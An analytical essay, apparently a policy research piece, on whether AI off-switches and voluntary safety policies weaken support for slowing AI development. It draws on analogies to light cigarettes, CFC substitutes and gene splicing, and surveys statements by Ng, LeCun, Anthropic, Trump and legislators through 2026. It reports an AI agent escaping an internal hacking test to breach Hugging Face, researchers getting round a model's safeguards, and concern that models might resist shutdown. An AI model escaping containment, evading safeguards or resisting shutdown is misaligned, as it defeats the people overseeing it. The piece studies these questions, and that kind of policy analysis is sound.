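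Some smokers worried about their health also appear to have switched to light cigarettes instead of quitting. A smoker who would otherwise have quit is worse off, so the offset can exceed 100%. Suppose 100 smokers face one unit of harm each, and the machine readings imply that light cigarettes are 30% less harmful. Without light cigarettes, 10 would quit, leaving 90 units of harm. If the other 90 switched and the readings were right, harm would fall to 63 units, an expected benefit of 27. If light cigarettes are no safer and 5 of the 10 who would have quit smoke them instead, harm rises to 95 units. The realised benefit is −5, and the offset is about 119%.

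It is uncertain how many people who switched to light cigarettes would otherwise have quit. Nicotine is addictive, so many of them might have kept smoking regular cigarettes. People who chose light brands may also have differed from other smokers in ways that affect comparisons between the two groups.

Tobacco companies had an interest in keeping people from quitting. *The World Health Organization's World No Tobacco Day 2020 Campaign* states that they promoted filters and light cigarettes as an alternative to quitting, although they knew these were no less harmful. According to *Older smokers could be the strongest supporters for U.S. government regulation*, internal documents show that the companies aimed low-tar advertising at older smokers because these smokers worried more about their health.

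Health leaders as well as the industry encouraged the hope of a safer product. *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health* reports that the US Surgeon General and the head of the American Medical Association advised people who would not quit to consider cigars or pipes. A fix can gain credibility from people who sincerely want to reduce harm.

Some researchers have more recently proposed limiting the nicotine in a cigarette to half a milligram, which would be much harder for smokers to defeat than light cigarettes are. An ordinary cigarette contains about 8 to 9 milligrams of nicotine and delivers about one, according to *Reduced nicotine content cigarettes in smokers of low socioeconomic status*. Light cigarettes contain about as much, so a smoker can get more by covering the holes in the filter. Under the proposed limit, a cigarette would contain less nicotine than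 an ordinary one delivers, so a smoker could not get the usual dose from one cigarette, however deeply they inhaled.

An instruction to stop and a power cut differ in a similar way, because only the instruction depends on the AI agent's cooperation. Shutdown tests could also mislead people, as the smoking machine did. Its readings were accurate for a machine, and a developer could likewise publish accurate results from drills that barely resemble an emergency.

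### Substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in products such as refrigerators and plastic foam. CFCs destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Scientists and environmentalists wanted a cut in production or a ban.

A technical fix helped the campaign to restrict CFCs. American companies opposed a ban until 1986, when DuPont, the largest producer, had developed substitutes, according to the Rapid Transition Alliance. The United States then led the push for a ban. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and initially agreed to cut the main CFCs to half their 1986 levels, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*.

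But American industry still opposed a ban for years after DuPont had a substitute. According to Dialogue Earth, the company identified HFC-134a in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980.

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute the agreement to DuPont's economic interests, the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international rules offered DuPont and a few other companies a more profitable market for new chemicals. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, likewise finds that DuPont and the British company ICI helped shape governments' positions.

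Restraint also helped produce the fix. DuPont spent $500 million developing substitutes in the few years after the treaty, according to MIT Technology Review. But NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records that in March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs. Later that month, a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere. Within three weeks of the refusal, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available.

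The fix worked well for the ozone layer, although HFC-134a is a strong greenhouse gas. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* estimates that the ozone treaties have helped prevent two million cases of skin cancer a year.

The CFC substitutes helped restraint because each refrigerator that used one did not need CFCs. Better sunscreen, by contrast, would have protected people from some of the harm while companies went on making CFCs, and those companies could have cited it as a reason to delay a ban.

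### How the cases compare

| | Gene splicing | Nuclear weapons | Cigarettes | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | Pause, then strict laws | Freeze by both superpowers | Quitting | Cuts or a ban |
| **Fix** | Secure laboratories and weakened organisms | Missile shield | Filters and "light" brands | Other chemicals |
| **Did the fix work?** | Perhaps, but it may not have been needed | Nobody built it | No | Yes |
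| **Safer activity or replacement?** | Safer activity | Protection from the weapons | Supposedly safer activity | Replacement |
| **Did its supporters oppose the restraint?** | Many had called for the pause | Yes, most of them | Yes, the companies did | At first |
| **What happened to the restraint?** | Rules replaced the pause and the bills failed | The Senate rejected it | Some smokers probably switched instead of quitting | Governments adopted and later strengthened it |

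In these cases, a fix's effect on restraint seems to depend more on whether it replaces an activity or makes it safer than on whether it works. Light cigarettes failed to make smoking safer but still persuaded some people not to quit. CFC substitutes worked and made a ban easier. The CFC case was the only one that involved a replacement, and the only one where the fix clearly helped restraint. A single case can't prove the pattern, but it is plausible because a company that sells the replacement can profit from restraint.

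Supporters' motives affected how they presented each fix. Tobacco companies sold light cigarettes as an alternative to quitting, and Reagan offered a missile shield as another way to reach the nuclear freeze movement's goal. Berg and his colleagues, by contrast, wanted containment so that research could resume under rules.

### Which case is closest to an AI off-switch

Gene splicing is the closest match. Containment let the research continue with less danger, as an off-switch would let AI development continue. In both cases, some of the people doing the work asked for restraint and safeguards at the same time, though they also stood to gain from continuing. The weakened bacteria also resemble one kind of off-switch, a chip that stops working when its licence expires, because they were meant to die outside the laboratory without anyone having to act.

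Berg's committee said that adequate containment could end the pause, and the researchers who wanted to resume then judged what was adequate. A conditional pause on AI development could have the same problem. If governments paused development until companies had "adequate" off-switches, the companies would have a strong incentive to build them, but also to argue for a low standard. Governments could reduce this problem by setting the required failure rate and test conditions in advance and having an outside body decide whether off-switches meet them.

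The good outcome of the gene-splicing case may not carry over to AI. Experts could test K-12 on volunteers, and the strain changed little from year to year. AI companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so a reassuring result for one model is weaker evidence about the next. Walters also points out that the federal government paid for most gene-splicing research in the 1970s. Scientists who broke the rules risked losing their grants, whereas the largest AI companies don't depend on research grants.

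An off-switch that has only been promised is more like SDI. If a president announced a research programme to make any future AI stoppable, campaigners for a slowdown would find it as hard to oppose as the nuclear freeze movement found SDI, and there would be no switch for voters to test. A switch that fails in use after passing tests that make it look more reliable than it is would be more like a light cigarette.

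An off-switch has least in common with the CFC substitutes, because it doesn't provide another way to get what frontier models offer. Narrow AI systems for medicine or engineering might provide one, if they gave customers most of the benefits with much less danger. A company that led the market in such systems could gain from limits on frontier models, as DuPont did from limits on CFCs.

### The bias in choosing famous cases

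These four cases are a biased sample. People remember them because the conflict was dramatic or the outcome striking. Few people write histories of safeguards that legislators adopted alongside a limit without much argument, or of promised fixes that nobody believed.

Suppose a technical fix weakened restraint in 10 of 100 cases where the two met, and historians were five times as likely to write about each of those 10 as about each of the others. Those cases would then make up about 36% of the historical record, even though the true rate was 10%. The record could also understate the rate, because if a fix prevented a campaign for restraint from forming, historians would have no campaign to write about.

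Hindsight also affects how historians judge each case. Asilomar looks like responsible self-regulation because gene splicing turned out to be fairly safe. If an engineered bacterium had escaped and killed thousands in 1980, the vote to end the pause would look reckless, even though the scientists would have had the same information when they voted.

A better study would begin with every serious proposal made during a given period for a moratorium on a technology, including obscure ones. Researchers would record whether anyone offered a technical fix and how much support the moratorium had before and after. They could then compare cases with a fix to similar cases without one.

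## Safety claims used against AI regulation

Opponents of slowing AI development could cite off-switches as a reason against regulation. Their public statements from 2016 to June 2026 give some idea of how often they made this argument.

A statement passes a strict test if the speaker gives a technical means of keeping AI safe, such as an off-switch, as a reason why a rule or a delay is unnecessary. The means need not exist yet, since Reagan's missile shield reassured people even though it was never built. A statement does not pass if the speaker calls AI safe but opposes a law for a different reason.

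A senator who votes against a pause because "we can always shut it down" is relying on a technical off-switch. Other arguments for the same vote don't. "The companies have promised to stop if it gets dangerous" relies on voluntary policies. "Nobody can build the safeguard this bill demands" is close to the opposite argument, since a safeguard that nobody can build shouldn't reassure anyone. "China won't stop" could come from a senator who thinks AI is extremely dangerous and has no faith in off-switches.

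### The "big red button" of 2016

Journalists took up the idea of an AI kill switch in 2016, when researchers at DeepMind and Oxford published work on safe interruptibility. On the World Economic Forum's website, *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence* (Myers, 2016) introduced the idea by referring to films about robot uprisings. TechRadar's *Don't panic* found it "comforting" that operators would be able to turn off superintelligent systems "no matter how big their egos get". According to Motherboard's *Google researchers have come up with an AI kill switch*, a safely interruptible AI "can always be shut down, no matter what". ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful* described the button as an attempt to limit how intelligent AI could become.

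Orseau and Armstrong had proved something much narrower, that some learning systems do not learn to prevent or seek interruptions. They did not build a switch or limit any system's intelligence. Their closest result to superintelligence was a proof about ideal agents that no real computer could run.

None of these lines opposes a law or a delay, so none passes the test. There was also little to oppose, because the best-known call for a pause came seven years later. The coverage shows how far perceived reliability can exceed actual reliability, even when nobody involved is trying to block a policy.

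### Ng and LeCun on the six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, explained why they opposed the pause in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*.

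When an audience member asked what would make a pause a good idea, Ng compared AI with research on dangerous germs. He approved of the Asilomar containment rules because even the most powerful governments can't shut off a germ once it has escaped. With AI, he said, governments can pass laws that make companies turn off their servers, so "we do have the option to shut things down relatively quickly", which he called "another strong defense".

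This is the clearest case, but Ng said "another" because he had already given several reasons against a pause. He had argued that a model better than GPT-4 would help a lot of people, that competing labs would not agree to slow down, and that a law to pause AI would be "really terrible innovation policy". He also thought AI escaping human control was implausible for decades, perhaps centuries. He would very likely have opposed the pause even if nobody had thought of an off-switch.

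Ng's argument depends on officials knowing which servers to turn off, but tracing the Hugging Face breach took days. It also depends on the model running on a company's servers, but Ng is a prominent defender of open-source AI, which anyone can run on their own machines.

LeCun is another example, though his safety claim is a prediction. He expected new ideas to make future systems "much more controllable", and thought it very unlikely that people could be clever enough to build a superintelligence but not clever enough to give it good objectives. In the same conversation, he said it was premature to discuss how to make human-level AI safe because nobody had a blueprint for it, and asked how anyone could design seat belts before the car existed. But if it is too early to work out how to make such a system safe, it also seems too early to be confident that people will control it.

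LeCun usually answers safety concerns by saying that engineers have made other technologies safe. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he points out that airliners became extremely safe through decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering. A supporter of slowing AI development could accept the comparison and ask for a similar amount of time to make AI safe.

LeCun explicitly mentioned an off-switch at a press event in Paris that June. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, quotes him saying that AI would "run on a data center somewhere with an off switch", and that if you realise it isn't safe, "you just don't build it". Taylor reports that he also rejected regulation meant to stall AI development, because he thought research should not be kept "under lock and key". In this account, he used the off-switch to answer the fear of an AI takeover rather than to oppose regulation,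 though a listener could easily have connected the two. His advice not to build unsafe systems depends on companies choosing to stop, which is hard when their competitors may not.

Elsewhere, LeCun objected to regulating research mainly because he thought it would concentrate power. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he warned that regulating open-source AI would let a handful of American and Chinese companies control the technology, and said this kept him up at night. He added that safe, controllable AI was possible, but his slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024), list "controllable & safe" among the things a future system should be, so he was describing a goal. He told Ng that governments should regulate AI products, as they do drugs and aeroplanes, but not research.

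### Responsible scaling policies

Later in 2023, people who mostly agreed that AI was dangerous began a different argument, over responsible scaling policies (RSPs). An RSP is a company's public statement of how capable a model it can handle safely with its current safeguards, and of what it will do if a model goes beyond that. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind. Legislators could copy this self-imposed, conditional pause into law, or treat it as a reason not to pass one.

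In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, complained that campaigners for a pause weren't asking for any specific policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should press companies and governments to write that condition into a responsible scaling policy (RSP). In his plan, companies would first promise to stop at certain levels of capability, and governments would then turn the promises into "hard regulation". Eventually, the developer of any model that might be able to seize control would have to show that it understood the model well enough to rule that out.

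Hubinger admitted that nobody yet knew how to test reliably what a model would try to do, such as whether it would ever try to convince people not to shut it down. So he was neither claiming that AI was under control nor opposing regulation, although his title sounds like an argument against a pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who was then at the foundation Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that if it were up to him, the whole world would pause AI development. He supported responsible scaling policies (RSPs) because people who disagreed about the danger could all accept them. He acknowledged that governments might see RSPs as sufficient and pass nothing stricter, but he considered this risk fairly low. He thought the companies' promises would become the minimum if voters wanted strict rules, and would be better than nothing if they didn't.

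Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, took a similar view in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, and that he would have serious reservations about them if he thought they made regulation harder. He estimated that a very good responsible scaling policy (RSP) could cut the risk tenfold, or by 90%. In the earlier break-even example, any measure that removed more than 32% of the risk was worth having even if it ended all hope of a slowdown, so an RSP that achieved this cut would be worth having too. But a policy that a company later abandons may remove almost none of the risk.

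In *Responsible Scaling Policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), Campos predicted that companies would "push hard for the misleading version" and that policymakers would probably accept it because it seemed to offer safety without slowing progress. He particularly disliked what he called the "white knight clause", which would let a company keep going if it feared that less careful rivals would get ahead. Every company thinks it is one of the good ones, so any of them could use the clause. He wanted to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and have each one begin with a warning that it was not a recommendation for public policy.

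Both sides have since proved partly right. Announcing the third version of its policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and that the principles behind these policies had informed laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice. Voluntary promises had therefore helped to produce regulation, as Hubinger had hoped. But Anthropic describes these rules as requiring developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, which is much milder than the binding limits he wanted. Karnofsky had worried that governments would do this, writing the companies' policies into law and going no further.

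The same revision removed the promise to pause. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The promise was the first well-known commitment to a conditional pause in AI, and it had lasted less than two and a half years. Anthropic also reported that its thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Legislators who want a conditional pause would face the same difficulty.

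Some people in AI safety now think that RSPs weakened the case for slowing AI development by taking up the time of people who might have made it. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had gone into testing models and designing conditional commitments, and argued that more of it could have gone into persuading governments to slow AI down. Others disputed the figure. One replied that political will for slowing had been so weak that the failure of RSPs was an even stronger argument against campaigning for an immediate pause. We can't test what would have happened if the effort had been spent differently. But if the first participant is right, safety policies can weaken support for slowing by diverting potential campaigners, even if they don't reassure voters.

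### The Seoul "kill switch"

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed voluntary commitments. In the most extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The Fortune article *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* (Sloan, 2024) reported that the agreement had no legal force and did not define the thresholds.

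The "kill switch" was a promise by companies to pause under certain conditions, and nobody had built a device. A reader who saw only the headline, which mentioned "Terminator-style risks", would reasonably have thought that companies could now turn off a rogue AI. This is almost the reverse of the usual worry about off-switches, because the public heard a promise of restraint described as a technical fix.

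The pledge does not pass the test because it was not itself an argument against regulation. Critics had anticipated that companies might use such pledges to argue against regulation. Sloan reports that after the previous summit, some participants signed a letter calling for "enforceable regulatory mandates" instead of voluntary measures.

### California's shutdown duty

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering the most powerful AI models. According to Fortune (2024), it barred developers from releasing a model that carried an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm", and required annual audits. Wiener called it a "light touch, basic safety bill". The April version required developers to be able to shut a model down fully and promptly unless they could show that it had no hazardous capabilities. It also required companies running large computing clusters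 to have a kill switch.

Ten trade groups opposed the bill in a letter published by SIIA (2024), a software industry association. They called its requirements "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible". They argued that the shutdown duty, together with liability for other people's use of a model, would discourage developers from releasing open-source models. The objection is serious for copies that other people have downloaded, but the letter gives no reason why a company could not shut down a model on its own servers.

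Cost was also a factor. A first violation could bring a fine of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, or $10 million for a $100 million model. Later violations could bring a fine of 30%.

One sentence in the letter nearly passes the strict test. The groups warned that the bill would hold businesses back from developing AI that could protect Californians from dangerous models built elsewhere. They used a technical means of safety as a reason not to regulate, but they argued that the law would delay it and did not claim that it made the law unnecessary. LeCun used the same reasoning against the six-month pause, saying that stopping research would reduce the knowledge people need to make AI safer.

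Other opponents also stressed what developers could not do. A letter hosted by Mozilla (2024) described the required outcomes as "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify". Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected to making developers guarantee that nobody could misuse a model. These arguments could easily have backfired, because supporters of slowing AI development can quote a company that tells legislators nobody can responsibly certify its product as safe.

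OpenAI (2024) did not mention the shutdown duty in its letter to Wiener. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the United States against China, and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It also listed its voluntary safety commitments to the White House, which comes closer to arguing that such commitments are enough, although OpenAI also supported several federal bills in the letter. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

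Some Democrats in Congress agreed with the companies. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren warned that companies might leave the state or stop releasing models there. Another letter on the same site argued that the bill would strengthen the largest AI companies at the expense of small ones and focused on "speculative misuse".

Ng also opposed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, although in 2023 he had called the government's ability to shut down servers a strong defence. In *California's proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk*, he objected to the bill's ambiguity and to the cost for open-source developers, who may have no income to pay lawyers and auditors. The two positions are compatible, because a government could order a company to turn off its servers without SB 1047. But they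 suggest that someone can cite an off-switch as a reason not to pause AI development and still oppose a law requiring one.

Senator Scott Wiener promised to narrow the shutdown requirement in his California AI bill to meet open-source developers' concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required less. His office described it as codifying voluntary commitments that companies had already made.

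In California, an off-switch was one of the strict demands in proposed AI legislation, and the industry fought it along with the rest. People who make the crowding-out argument usually expect companies to offer an off-switch so that legislators will drop stricter demands. Legislators ended up with rules based on voluntary policies, which fits the worry that RSPs will crowd out stricter regulation better than it fits the same worry about off-switches.

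### Sacks, China and the postponed order

In federal policy, the argument about rivals was more prominent. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan removed many rules on AI research. A December 2025 executive order said global dominance in AI required American companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

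David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, made the case most often. At Davos in January 2026 he said that with 1,200 different state AI laws "we could lose the AI race", and blamed a Western "fit of pessimism". In June he put the American lead over China at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). If he was right, and China kept up its pace, the United States could have paused alone for three months and stayed ahead, but not for a year. This argument doesn't depend on AI being safe, because a lead of that size would be just as easy to lose if no off-switch worked.

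The argument had its clearest success in May 2026. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed unprecedented hacking ability, officials drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily let national security agencies test their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support, and that some company executives were already travelling to Washington for the signing on 21 May when Trump postponed it indefinitely.

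Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that Trump told reporters the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had spoken to him shortly beforehand. A month earlier, Trump had said there should be safeguards or a kill switch for AI, but he did not cite either as a reason for postponing the executive order.

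Sacks reportedly told Trump he feared that voluntary testing would work like a licensing system and slow the release of new models, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. So he opposed a mild safety measure because he expected it to lead to a stricter one. If he believed that mild measures crowd out strict ones, he should have welcomed voluntary testing.

Public opinion doesn't explain the postponement either; a few people with access to the president were enough to stop the order. In a Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters that Kahn cites, 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87% wanted it to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, which is a reason for some caution about the results, but there is no sign that voters had lost interest because they felt safe.

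### Who passes the strict test

| Statement | Main reasons against a rule or delay | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports on interruptibility, 2016 | None | No |
| Ng on the six-month pause, 2023 | Benefits of AI, impracticality, and governments' power to shut down servers | Yes |
| LeCun on the six-month pause, 2023 | Value of research, and future systems will be more controllable | Yes, on a prediction |
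| LeCun in Paris, 2023 | Research should stay open | Nearly |
| Hubinger, Karnofsky and Christiano on RSPs, 2023 | None; they wanted regulation | No |
| Companies at Seoul, 2024 | None | No |
| Trade groups on SB 1047, 2024 | Vague or infeasible duties, harm to open source, cost | No |
| OpenAI on SB 1047, 2024 | Federal rules are better; competition with China | No |
| Sacks, 2026 | Competition with China, slower releases | No |
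| Trump on the postponed order, 2026 | The lead over China | No |

Only Ng and LeCun meet the test, both in the same 2023 conversation. They are eminent researchers who were arguing against a pause, and neither relied mainly on the safety claim. Arguments about feasibility, open source and the need for federal rules mattered more than safety claims in California, as did competition with China in Washington.

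These are prominent statements, not a random sample. A fuller count would include companies' 2025 submissions on federal AI policy and what their lobbyists say in private, where a company might be more willing to cite its off-switch.

The test can also miss crowding-out, because a legislator who feels reassured may never propose a slowdown and so leave no statement to classify. Or it can pick up an argument that had no effect, as probably happened with Ng, who had many other reasons to oppose the pause.

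In 2024 the industry was telling California's legislators that a guaranteed shutdown was too much to ask, so it could hardly have offered them one as reassurance. A company that had a tested off-switch and wanted to avoid a slowdown could make that offer.

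## Whether kill-switch bills have displaced calls for a slowdown

In 2026 both kill-switch laws and an AI slowdown had powerful supporters in the United States, which makes that year the closest thing to a direct test of whether one displaces the other. A kill-switch bill could displace a slowdown by making people who had wanted one feel safe enough to stop supporting it. It could also use up the little time Congress gives to AI, even if everyone stayed just as worried.

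### From April to the Hugging Face breach

In an interview that Fox Business aired on 15 April, three months before the incident that made the idea of a kill switch famous, President Trump said there "should be" one, or at least some safeguards. In May he postponed an order on testing new models. In June he signed another, which let companies decide whether the government would review their models, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

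Also in June, an export control directive led Anthropic to disable two models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of the models, Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both for all users because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Garekar cites the episode as proof that the White House already has a "kill switch".

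In mid-July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own and combined a GPT model with one it had not yet released. The models had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability, which prompted them to attempt complex attacks.

Two days after the disclosure, Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering a slow-down or shutdown. One trigger is a "loss-of-control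 scenario", in which a model does something risky that its developer didn't intend (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). A company could owe $2 million a day for lacking a working switch and $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order.

Amodei and other AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in the same month, while Congress was considering kill-switch legislation. Semafor described industry leaders as joining calls for a pause, but the signatories asked for the means to slow down, namely "technical and governance tools" that could "buy time to address emerging risks".

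Trump's reaction to the breach was mixed. "We're looking at controls," he told reporters about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (2026). But with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in the room, he also said "I don't want to restrict", saying the United States might then fall behind China.

### September's calls for a slowdown

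In the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed and put the danger above 10% within the next decade. Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work.

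On 12 September Amodei published his essay on pacing. He warned that within six to twelve months, AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk agreed with the call to slow down, and Garekar reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported it too.

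Trump rejected the idea the next day, saying that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*, points out that three of the companies asking for a slowdown build most of the frontier models the United States is using to race China.

On 15 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. The bill would have required developers to install a way for people to shut their systems down. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it.

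By 20 October, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a competing bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) describes the bill as a sign of lawmakers' fears.

In November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. Trump had already threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if they did. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each house, so any AI bill he opposes will need many Republican votes to become law. By mid-November, Giella found little movement towards putting new AI standards into federal law.

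### What Moran and Trump said in full

Moran said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", which looks like strong evidence that a kill switch can replace a slowdown. In his full statement, he argued that the problem of control requires "achievable policy" and that stewardship means making sure people can still control what they build. He treated progress as inevitable and good, and the switch as a condition of pursuing it responsibly.

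But Moran made the remark seven weeks before the company heads called for a slowdown, and there is no sign that he had ever supported one. Crowding-out requires someone to withdraw support. His statement doesn't show what he would have done without the bill. He might have done nothing about AI, in which case the bill gained a Republican supporter for regulation without reducing support for a slowdown. Or the breach might have frightened him into accepting a delay, and the slowdown lost a vote because of the bill.

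Trump's April remark is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the full exchange, which appears in Senate Democrats' *Transcript* (2026), the interviewer, Maria Bartiromo, was asking about banks. The Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had reportedly called an emergency meeting with the largest banks because criminals might use an Anthropic model to hack them faster than they could respond. Trump said the threat was "not systemic" and that "we'll work it out".

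Bartiromo later asked whether government should have some safeguards, and whether there should be a kill switch "for some of these AI agents". Trump replied, "There should be but let me say we're leading in AI", and went on to talk about China, new power plants and how AI could make banking safer. He may have been agreeing to safeguards, a kill switch or both, and he didn't bring up the kill switch himself. Nobody in the interview mentioned slowing AI development, so his answer can't show that he preferred a kill switch to a slowdown.

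Trump's remark that people will "always have something to stop them" fits the crowding-out argument better. Raw Story's *'So striking'* (2026) gives a longer version, from a clip in which he responds to the threat of AI going rogue. "It's going to be fine," he says, and adds that "we'll have a little gear" for any robot that people don't like. The commentator David Pakman, who played the clip, objected that this might work for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for superhuman AI. In what seems a generous reading, Axios took the remark as a hint at the shutdown technology that companies are developing.

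Trump was calming a fear by predicting that an off-switch will exist. He did not cite any particular switch or, in the clip, use the prediction as a reason to reject a slowdown. His confidence also undermines the case for a kill-switch law, since Congress would not need to require a switch that will always exist anyway. If voters came to share that confidence, they might lose interest in Lieu and Moran's bill as well as in slowing AI.

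In a social media post on 14 September, Trump came closer to the argument that critics of off-switches fear. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". According to JC Post's *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI* (2026), he added that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He was presumably referring to the June directive. If so, he was citing the government's earlier use of an off-switch as a reason to have no other controls.

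Trump's argument nearly meets the strict test for safety claims, which Ng met in 2023 by citing governments' power to shut down servers. But Trump relied as much on a president's judgment as on any such power, and his post dismissed shutdown laws along with everything else.

Trump also had other reasons. On 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay, a reporter asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, and he replied, "No, I don't have any." An off-switch therefore couldn't have relieved his fear of extinction, because he said he had none. On 14 September he told Huang in a live phone call that the danger was "a hoax", and the next day *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump had recast the safety debate in personal terms.

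His concern about China, by contrast, hardly changed. He raised it immediately after mentioning a kill switch in April, after mentioning controls in July, and when he rejected the slowdown in September. He would very probably have rejected the slowdown even if nobody had proposed an off-switch.

### People who wanted both

Most of the prominent supporters of a slowdown in 2026 also wanted off-switches, or were at least building them. Jack Clark, Amodei's co-founder, raised the idea of mandatory kill switches within two days of Amodei's essay. According to The News International, Altman did not accept competition as a reason to be reckless, and said OpenAI was working on shut-offs that trigger automatically. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI presented its switches as a reason to continue development at full speed.

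The companies' support for a slowdown was conditional. Amodei argued that voluntary action by one company would not be enough, and called for common standards among democracies and negotiations with authoritarian governments. If those never come, a company could resume its old pace without breaking its word, and by then it might have a tested off-switch to cite in its defence. Anthropic has already dropped one promise to pause. The companies' behaviour in September therefore doesn't rule out off-switches displacing support for a slowdown later.

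The Future of Life Institute has less to gain from faster AI development. In April it welcomed Trump's remark on kill switches while opposing the building of highly superhuman AI. If the prospect of a switch had softened its position, its later statements should have been milder. But on 28 September, its policy director responded to a joint statement by heads of state by demanding pressure on companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI). On 18 November, the institute published criticism of Anthropic for a "reckless race" towards recursive self-improvement.

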